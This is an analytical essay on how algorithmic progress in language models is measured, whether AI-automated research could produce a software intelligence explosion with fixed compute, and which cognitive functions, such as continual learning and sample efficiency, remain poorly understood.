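Byrnes divides progress in language models into five parts. The first is improvements to the core learning method, which he guesses have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. The second is inventions that let models handle long texts, and he can't quantify their value. The third is engineering for particular chips, which has a ceiling because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation. The fourth is better data. The fifth is changes that he doesn't think can be measured as efficiency gains, such as training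 on human preferences, step-by-step reasoning and the ability to handle images.

He suspects that some insiders count progress from engineering twice. Suppose a company's utilisation drops from 60% to 40% when it adds chips, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%, making training 1.5 times as efficient as it was just after the expansion. Anyone who counts this gain as algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute is counting part of the improvement twice.

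To check his breakdown, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's estimate, GPT-2 took 32 of Google's chips a week to train in 2019, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Nanochat takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving could consist of:

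- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning methods
- 2.5-fold from engineering
- 8-fold from better data

These multiply to 600, but only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to fit the total. Swapping the figures for data and learning methods would give the same result. The check shows that a 600-fold fall in cost doesn't require a 600-fold improvement in algorithms, but not how much each part contributed. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

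The critic who compared utilisation across six years also argued that Byrnes relied too heavily on the few components Gundlach and colleagues tested, when researchers had produced more than forty. One of them, a training procedure called Muon, might double efficiency by itself. A co-author of the Gundlach paper replied that Muon and several of the others fell outside the period it covered, which ended in 2023. The paper's figures are therefore a poor basis for claims about later progress. Byrnes raised his estimate for core methods after readers pointed out inventions he had missed.

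The same critic noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two models from 2023 on one test with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that the data might explain it, since Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. The models differed in both data and training details, so neither Byrnes nor the critic could show what caused the difference. Only experiments that change one of these at a time, like Patel and Han's, could show that.

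### Methods that make large runs possible

Measuring methods by the compute they save undervalues those that let developers use more compute. As networks grow, the corrections made during training can become so large that learning breaks down, or so small that it stops. Memory can also run out, or chips can spend too long waiting for data. Patel and Han think that removing such obstacles was the main contribution of research on model design. If so, their 3.7-fold figure is a poor measure of that research's value.

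Gundlach and colleagues agree that their measure misses much of this. Some of the changes they tested save little compute but make training more stable. Others, such as FlashAttention, reduce the time and energy a run takes without changing the number of operations. Methods for splitting a model across many chips also save no operations, but the largest models could not be trained without them. Similarly, according to Byrnes, the original Transformer needed so much memory for long texts that beyond a certain length its chips did almost no useful work, until researchers found designs that needed less memory.

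If a method lets a run use 1,000 times more compute but doesn't save any, its compute-equivalent gain at small scale is one, the same as no improvement. The growth it makes possible is counted entirely under hardware. A large share of the gains attributed to data in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that research on design mattered little, though this doesn't make the estimates for data wrong.

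### Limits on the supply of data

If better data has driven much of the progress, the supply of such data could also become a limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between having too little data of a familiar kind, having data that shows a skill performed badly, and having no data on a skill at all. For example, finished financial spreadsheets don't record the steps an analyst took to build them. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such spreadsheets as demonstrations.

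Most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same public archive of web pages, and there is a limit to the gains from selecting better pages. Models can write more text, but Forethought notes that training only on model-written text often works less well than mixing it with human writing.

Data quality may be harder to raise once it reaches the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can filter out bad examples or pay experts to produce good ones. After that, there are no better examples to collect, so AI systems would have to create them, perhaps by spending much more time on each answer. Reinforcement learning already does this in some areas, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Forethought expects progress to slow at this point but not to stop. It adds that data in many fields has already been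 approaching expert level, and that if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

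## Whether algorithms can advance without more computing power

Better methods can make up for having fewer chips in a single training run. It is harder to say whether researchers could keep finding better methods if computing power stopped growing, because it has always grown so far. The question matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. If they could keep improving their own software with a fixed stock of chips, AI might advance very quickly.

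### The same result with fewer chips

Export controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's access to the best chips, but it still produced a frontier model, DeepSeek-V3. The final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many hours (30.84 million) on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek reduced its chip time by using lower-precision arithmetic, a more compact way of storing information about earlier text, and a mixture-of-experts design. The two companies also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these methods.

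Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which was released five years later and trained with roughly the same amount of compute. It infers from the comparison that algorithms became two to five times as efficient each year. At that rate, GPT-3's methods would have needed about 30 to 3,000 times as much compute to match the newer model. Chess suggests that hardware is less able to make up for weaker algorithms, since no practical amount of it would bring the 1995 champion program up to the standard of an engine written twenty years later.

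These comparisons count only the compute used to train the finished model. In the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI trained much larger models and ran experiments on a growing stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. So even when two models take the same compute to train, finding the methods behind the newer one may have required more.

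### Why testing ideas takes compute

Researchers usually have to train a model with an idea to find out whether it works. Training a small model takes less compute, but the result can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Good ideas can also fail at small scale. Training GPT-2 to reason in long chains would probably have been a waste of time, so someone who tried it in 2019 might have given up on a good idea.

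Josephson, Jack Sanderson and three colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to find out how common this is. They divided past innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They added several to a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a ninth of the original's size, and measured how much compute this saved in learning to predict web text. Together, three innovations that they expected to help at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no training compute at this size. When it was new, in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models. Those models had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

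The team estimated from the published literature that the Transformer brought a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models. Josephson estimates that innovations of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain and concludes that progress without more compute would be much harder than it looks.

The 99% figure depends almost entirely on the Transformer and its derivatives. The team also ran its own tests at only one small scale, so they can't show how any of the gains change with compute. More fundamentally, a method that needs large-scale compute to reach its full value can still be discovered without it. Epoch AI describes an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments in which the Transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do that many operations in about a second. A researcher with very little compute could therefore have seen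 that the Transformer was better, though not how much better it would become with more compute.

Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though there are now fewer training runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that what counts as small has changed. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small for a leading company today, but it would have been enormous a few years ago. If he is right, leading companies could still test many ideas if the world's compute were frozen at today's level, but not if it were frozen at the 2019 level.

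### Replacing experiments with thought

Suppose that AI systems supplied a hundred times as much research labour, but no extra chips. They could design experiments more carefully and discard bad ideas before testing them. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2% more compute per worker. If σ is 0, it won't change the mix, because the work needs the two inputs in fixed proportions.

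The usual formula, when both inputs start out equally important, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is research effort, K is research compute and L is labour, each set to 1 at the start. If L rises to 100 and K stays at 1, research effort rises about 30-fold with σ at 2, but less than twofold with σ at 0.5. In the second case, even an unlimited supply of researchers could never more than double it. Whenever σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort.

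Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how companies responded to changing prices. They used 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With compute itself as the input, they found a σ of 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, they found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

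The same history can support both results. In a simplified example, wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. The company has responded strongly to the lower price, so σ is 2. But if its largest models have also grown 100-fold, each researcher can run only as many frontier-scale experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. The company has not cut back on these experiments despite the higher price, so σ is 0. Which value is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve.

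Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had little direct information on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Because the second model holds training compute fixed, this assumption fixes research compute too, and the estimate depends mostly on changes in headcount. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculate compute prices differently.

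In the second model, researchers might also get around the bottleneck by running smaller experiments. If they can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage wouldn't change the long-run result, but AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests could keep increasing the number of useful experiments.

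Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments would be the best way to make progress on such disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask the laboratory's managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

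### Returns to research and the software intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. An explosion isn't certain if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued that feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome these diminishing returns, even with hardware nearly fixed.

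Their argument depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, it quadruples efficiency. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many systems.

Suppose these AI researchers take 12 months to double the total amount of research ever done. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is 2, there are now four times as many researchers, so they finish it in six months and the one after that in three. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would fit into two years. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, there are only 1.4 times as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 17 months, and progress keeps slowing. An explosion therefore requires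 r to be above 1.

Real systems would stop following this arithmetic well before growth became infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce, however large the improvements. Frontier training runs now last months. AI researchers would have to shorten them drastically, or improve systems without retraining them, to keep reducing the time between generations.

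Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for image recognition, and 1.89 for language models. Of these four, only the language model estimate has a range entirely above 1.

Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, thinks that r alone is not enough. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute yields on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, progress is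 limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

For efficiency, he estimates that the compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff grow 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, 0.92/0.86, gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and assumes that the tasks in AI research are distributed in length like those in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that still requires people, which gives a return of 3.45. Because the return is lower for efficiency, efficiency is the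 more likely obstacle.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli varied his inputs, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and staff are its only research input. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that all research inputs, including experimental compute, grow about threefold a year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency rate by that growth rate would give a return of 0.84 instead of 1.07, which would turn an explosion into a slowdown.

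### When training runs stop growing

Estimates of r divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. If some methods save more compute as training runs get larger, part of the measured efficiency growth is due to hardware, and r will be lower once hardware stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing unless T also grows.

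Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this reduces r but argues the reduction is probably small. In his example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the measured gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3-fold, which Davidson rounds to three.

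For an explosion with fixed hardware, the company should instead test how well the 2026 methods do with only the 2025 compute. Suppose matching the resulting model with the 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain is then 2.5 × 10²⁵ / 10²⁵, or 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is three-quarters of the gain originally measured.

The correction is modest because the comparison covers only one year. The 2025 and 2026 methods both include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over LSTMs cancels out. The comparison can overrate only methods introduced during that year, and only because compute grew over the same period.

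Davidson says he made up the numbers, and he is guessing that companies measure progress this way, so the example explains why the correction could be small but isn't evidence that it is. Even a small correction could be decisive near the threshold, since reducing r by a quarter would lower it from 1.2 to 0.9. Two months earlier, in Forethought's analysis of data bottlenecks, Davidson wrote that holding training compute constant might halve r, which could "very plausibly block" an explosion.

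Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, sees two errors in earlier estimates of r. Many assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year, whereas his best guess is tenfold. He says that correcting this raises r several-fold, but r compares logarithmic rates, so it should only about double. The estimates also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting that would lower r. Ho can't say which error is larger, but his review of the evidence made him think an explosion less likely than before. He still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year of AI research being automated.

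Ho and Davidson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ho relies on Gundlach and colleagues' results, which compare methods many years apart, where scale-dependence is strongest. He also acknowledges that gains from better data may depend less on scale. If most recent progress came from data, AI researchers might be able to continue it by building better problems for reinforcement learning, without larger training runs.

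### How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI companies already use AI in their research, so outsiders can try to estimate the strength of this feedback before it becomes fully automatic. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product is greater than 1, progress can speed up without any growth in outside inputs.

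One estimate measures capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Gaining one point on this index takes about 15% more effective compute. The estimate uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each grow about threefold a year. For AI improvements to keep producing further improvements, a one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

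The best available figure for the actual increase comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be about 12-fold to reach the threshold.

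Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumed return to research. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a fourfold gain, if real, would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. However, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs compute.

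The companies publish other measures, but none shows how much faster the science advances. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better models. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. This measures how much the company uses AI, not how much it benefits.

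Self-reports may be especially unreliable here. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 claimed gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below Anthropic's figure. An influential study of experienced programmers found that the AI tools of early 2025 made them less productive. Anthropic has also sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, which could be much better evidence. But as Tadepalli notes, it published only totals, not the tasks or their individual ratings.

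The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he says that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His chart cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the shortfall is less than twofold if Anthropic's survey is right. With the rest of that model unchanged, a five- to tenfold shortfall would mean that 16 points of progress had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That range is plausible for research as a whole, given what METR's respondents reported for their own work, but nobody outside the companies can check it. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

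### Fast engineering and slow ideas

AI may speed up some parts of research enormously and others hardly at all. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects models to be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years. He explains in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that this work suits AI because progress is easy to check, for example by measuring how much text each chip processes per second. He thinks AI could automate pre-training research in two to three years, at least for choosing designs and data for the current type of model, but he doesn't expect this to make models very different in nature.

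This kind of progress has a ceiling, since utilisation can't exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues show that a bottleneck can also limit progress without such a ceiling. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run still needs 55% of the original compute, and no further improvement to the same process can take it below 50%. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

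Lambert's distinction matters most if human-level AI needs something that existing designs lack. Automated engineering would make it easier to try out new ideas, including ideas for learning from much less data, but a person or an AI would still have to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that AI could accelerate in tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly elsewhere. They add that a system pursuing better test scores might discover a more general method of learning, which would extend the progress to other tasks.

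More copies of an AI model may not help much with the hardest ideas. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* examines experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. The agents often solved problems faster, but on harder problems the gain diminished very quickly and sometimes stopped. This seriously undermines the assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Estimates of r partly account for this, because they come from periods when growing numbers of human researchers also duplicated one another's work. But copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than different people do, which would make r lower for AI researchers than history suggests. Naam says that the experimental data are limited.

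A shortage of data could also slow AI research. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers first on current techniques, which it can learn from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs. If AI then invents a successor to the Transformer, there will be no comparable body of material on the new technique. AI systems could write their own examples, but producing enough of them would take time and compute, so the systems might become worse at research for a while after inventing it.

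Davidson, who wrote the analysis, thinks that a lack of data would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing one. If three successive advances would otherwise take 12, six and three months, and the lack of data made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, nine and four and a half months, so each would still be faster than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. His argument depends on the percentage delay staying about the same at every step. It could grow as AI moved further from anything people had written about, unless AI also became much better at learning from a few examples.

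## How to tell which cognitive functions are least understood

More chips and automated engineering help least with abilities that nobody knows how to improve. Three tests help identify them. The algorithm test is whether anyone can state a procedure that performs a mental function. The brain test is whether evidence from brains supports that procedure over the alternatives. The performance test is whether an artificial system performs the function as well as people do.

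A function can pass one test and fail another. Language models write fluent prose, so everyday writing passes the performance test, although nobody knows how the brain produces it. The algorithm test is harder to apply, because developers wrote the training procedure but not the procedure the trained model follows. Lindsay (2022) points out in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers know as little about the abstract algorithms inside trained networks as about the brain's. Language therefore passes the algorithm test only if a training procedure counts as an algorithm for the skill.

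How the brain recognises objects is somewhat better understood. Lindsay cites experiments in which networks trained to recognise objects could also predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. This is some evidence that the networks and the visual cortex process images in similar ways, but it is far from identifying the steps involved.

If a cognitive function fails the performance test, AI still lacks something. A function that fails only the brain test shows a gap in neuroscience, which may not limit AI.

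### Marr's three levels

The tests correspond roughly to a distinction that the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio drew between three levels of understanding a system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries it out.

Take a computer chip that adds 6 and 3. At the computational level, it receives two numbers and produces their sum. At the algorithmic level, it represents the numbers in binary, as 110 and 011, and works through the columns from right to left:

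- 0 and 1 make 1, so it writes 1.
- 1 and 1 make 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1.
- 1, 0 and the carried 1 make 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again.
- The last carried 1 goes in front, which gives 1001, or 9.

At the implementation level, each column has a small circuit called a one-bit adder. The adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. One common type, the NAND gate, turns its output off only when both inputs are on.

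A different procedure could give the same sum, such as counting up three from 6 or looking up the answer in a memorised table. The same procedure could also run on different machinery, such as a person with pencil and paper. Someone who saw only the questions and answers could not tell these possibilities apart. Timing might help, because counting up takes longer for 6 + 9 than for 6 + 3, while looking up the answer may not. The brain test requires this kind of evidence.

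The performance test covers only the computational level. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) likewise notes that replacing part of a system with something that has the same inputs and outputs preserves the function but does not show how the original part performed it.

### A known chip as a test of neuroscience

The brain test is only as reliable as neuroscientists' methods for telling one algorithm from another. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried these methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early video game consoles. Engineers understand this chip at all of Marr's levels. An earlier project had photographed it and traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors, producing the equivalent of a brain's connectome, or complete wiring map. Jonas and Kording used this map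 to run an exact simulation of the chip starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

The researchers first imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time. Disabling a transistor made no difference in nearly half the cases and stopped all three games from starting in nearly half. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, and only one of the games happened to depend on those jobs as it started, so the result doesn't show that the chip has special Donkey Kong transistors.

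Other methods were equally misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A neuroscientist who found a neuron like this might conclude that it represents brightness, but the five transistors that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for finding which parts of the chip influence others identified some connections correctly and missed others.

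Analysing all the transistors together worked better. It picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is how an engineering student would explain the chip.

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* collected reactions when a draft appeared in 2016. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". He argued that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas learning changes the brain's circuits. The brain also has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and evolution has made it highly specialised. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, saying that researchers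 can assign functions to areas of the brain but "don't actually understand how the brain computes".

Most of the differences Sejnowski raises between the brain and the chip make the brain harder to study, so they do little to defend the methods. Specialisation is an exception. Jonas and Kording accept that studying what single units respond to may be more justified in the brain, because its areas are more clearly divided by function. But engineers can describe the chip as a hierarchy of parts, and Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised this way.

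The experiment also lacked a theory to test, which neuroscientists normally have. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Their result is therefore strong evidence that larger recordings alone won't reveal the brain's algorithms, but only weak evidence against experiments that compare specific theories. Such theories are scarce, however. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* argues that molecular biology guides research on the brain's molecules, but nothing comparable exists for cells and larger structures.

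Lindsay proposes testing the methods on artificial neural networks instead. These resemble brains more closely than a chip does, and researchers can still observe and alter every part. Since nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, researchers can't unconsciously steer their analysis towards the right answer. They would use a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then check it by predicting the effect of changing the network. Studies of artificial networks have already cast doubt on the old assumption that a neuron is important if it responds strongly to one particular thing. In some networks, having units that responded this way was associated with worse performance.

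For most functions, the brain test is inconclusive because nobody has the evidence to choose between the proposed algorithms.

### Profiles of ability

For the performance test, a useful place to start is the set of scores behind the totals that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. Each ability is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
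| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models. The storage tasks include summarising the end of a story that the user shared the day before and applying a format agreed earlier in the week. Developers partly make up for this gap by giving the model long notes to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this workaround to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. In retrieval, both models produced ideas quickly but got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

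A low score doesn't always mean a function is poorly understood. GPT-5 lost points for speed partly because it processed images and sound slowly, and faster hardware could improve that without any new ideas. The scores also depend on the judgement of whoever grades the tasks, and newer models may have closed some of the gaps.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, so a zero for memory should matter more than a zero for speed. He proposes weighting each ability mainly by how closely it is associated with general intelligence in people, adjusted for how much other abilities depend on it. In his example, reasoning gets 14%, speed 6% and storage 7%.

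These weights do not solve the problem he describes. They would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64, because storage, which GPT-5 lacks completely, counts for less than it does under equal weights. This is probably because the associations come from differences between people, almost all of whom can form lasting memories, so the data can't show what happens to a mind with no storage. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional and acknowledges that experiments on AI systems would be a better basis for them. But under any weighted sum, a system can make up the lost points elsewhere, so the geometric mean suits an indispensable ability better.

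Reynolds's other objection, which is more useful for finding gaps, is that Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability only once. A system might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, after losing access to the earlier session. He would therefore also measure whether a system retains what it was taught across sessions without outside help, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts.

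*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a different list. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware, but recommends measuring it separately.

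They would give AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition, launched by Google, to create the missing tests. Until good tests exist, a machine could have a serious weakness in one of these areas that no one has measured.

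The choice of list can also change whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. It finds that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports the claim only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a full profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

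### The candidates

Almost every function fails the brain test, so using that test alone would put most of the mind on the list. Writing and mathematics can be left off because machines already do them well. Metacognition and social cognition might belong on it, but without better tests nobody can tell how far machines fall short. Seven candidates remain, in no order of how long they may stay unexplained:

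- Learning from few examples. GPT-5 got half the points for working out the rule behind a pattern, and none for inferring an unstated rule from feedback on its guesses.
- Credit assignment, which means working out which internal connections or earlier actions caused a result, so that they can be changed. Engineers have an algorithm that does this in artificial networks, but nobody has established what the brain does. It is on the list because so much other learning depends on it.
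- Continual learning, or acquiring new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. The reason is the zero for storing long-term memories.
- World models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will develop, including under one's own actions. Hendrycks and colleagues name them among the barriers to AGI. GPT-5 got half the points for visual perception, which includes spotting physically impossible events in videos, and none for visual reasoning.
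- Long-range planning. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, but the sample task was a two-week trip to three cities. Success at that is weak evidence about projects that last months and change along the way.
- Innate drives, such as hunger and curiosity. Tests of ability leave them out, and Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do as separate from what it can do. Nobody can yet write down in full how the brain specifies its drives.
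- Consciousness. Researchers have no agreed task that would show whether a machine has it, so they can't apply the performance test. They also disagree about what consciousness does, which leaves them without even a description at Marr's computational level for an algorithm to satisfy.

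## Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than AI systems, but the size of the difference depends on what counts as data and how much the learner already knew. If unfair comparisons account for most of the difference, existing methods and more computing power might remove the rest. Otherwise, the brain probably does something that AI researchers haven't discovered yet.

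### Counting a lifetime of words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, so an 18-year-old has heard or read roughly 200 million words. Frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel calls this "close to a million fold difference".

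A million is the top of the range. It requires a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, whereas ten trillion would give a ratio of 50,000. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Patel also estimates that counting what people see, hear and feel would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which makes the ratio much smaller:

| Human experience by adulthood | Model with 15 trillion tokens | Model with 40 trillion | Model with 200 trillion |
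|---|---|---|---|
| Words only (200 million) | 75,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All senses, low estimate (20 billion) | 750 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| All senses, high estimate (200 billion) | 75 | 200 | 1,000 |

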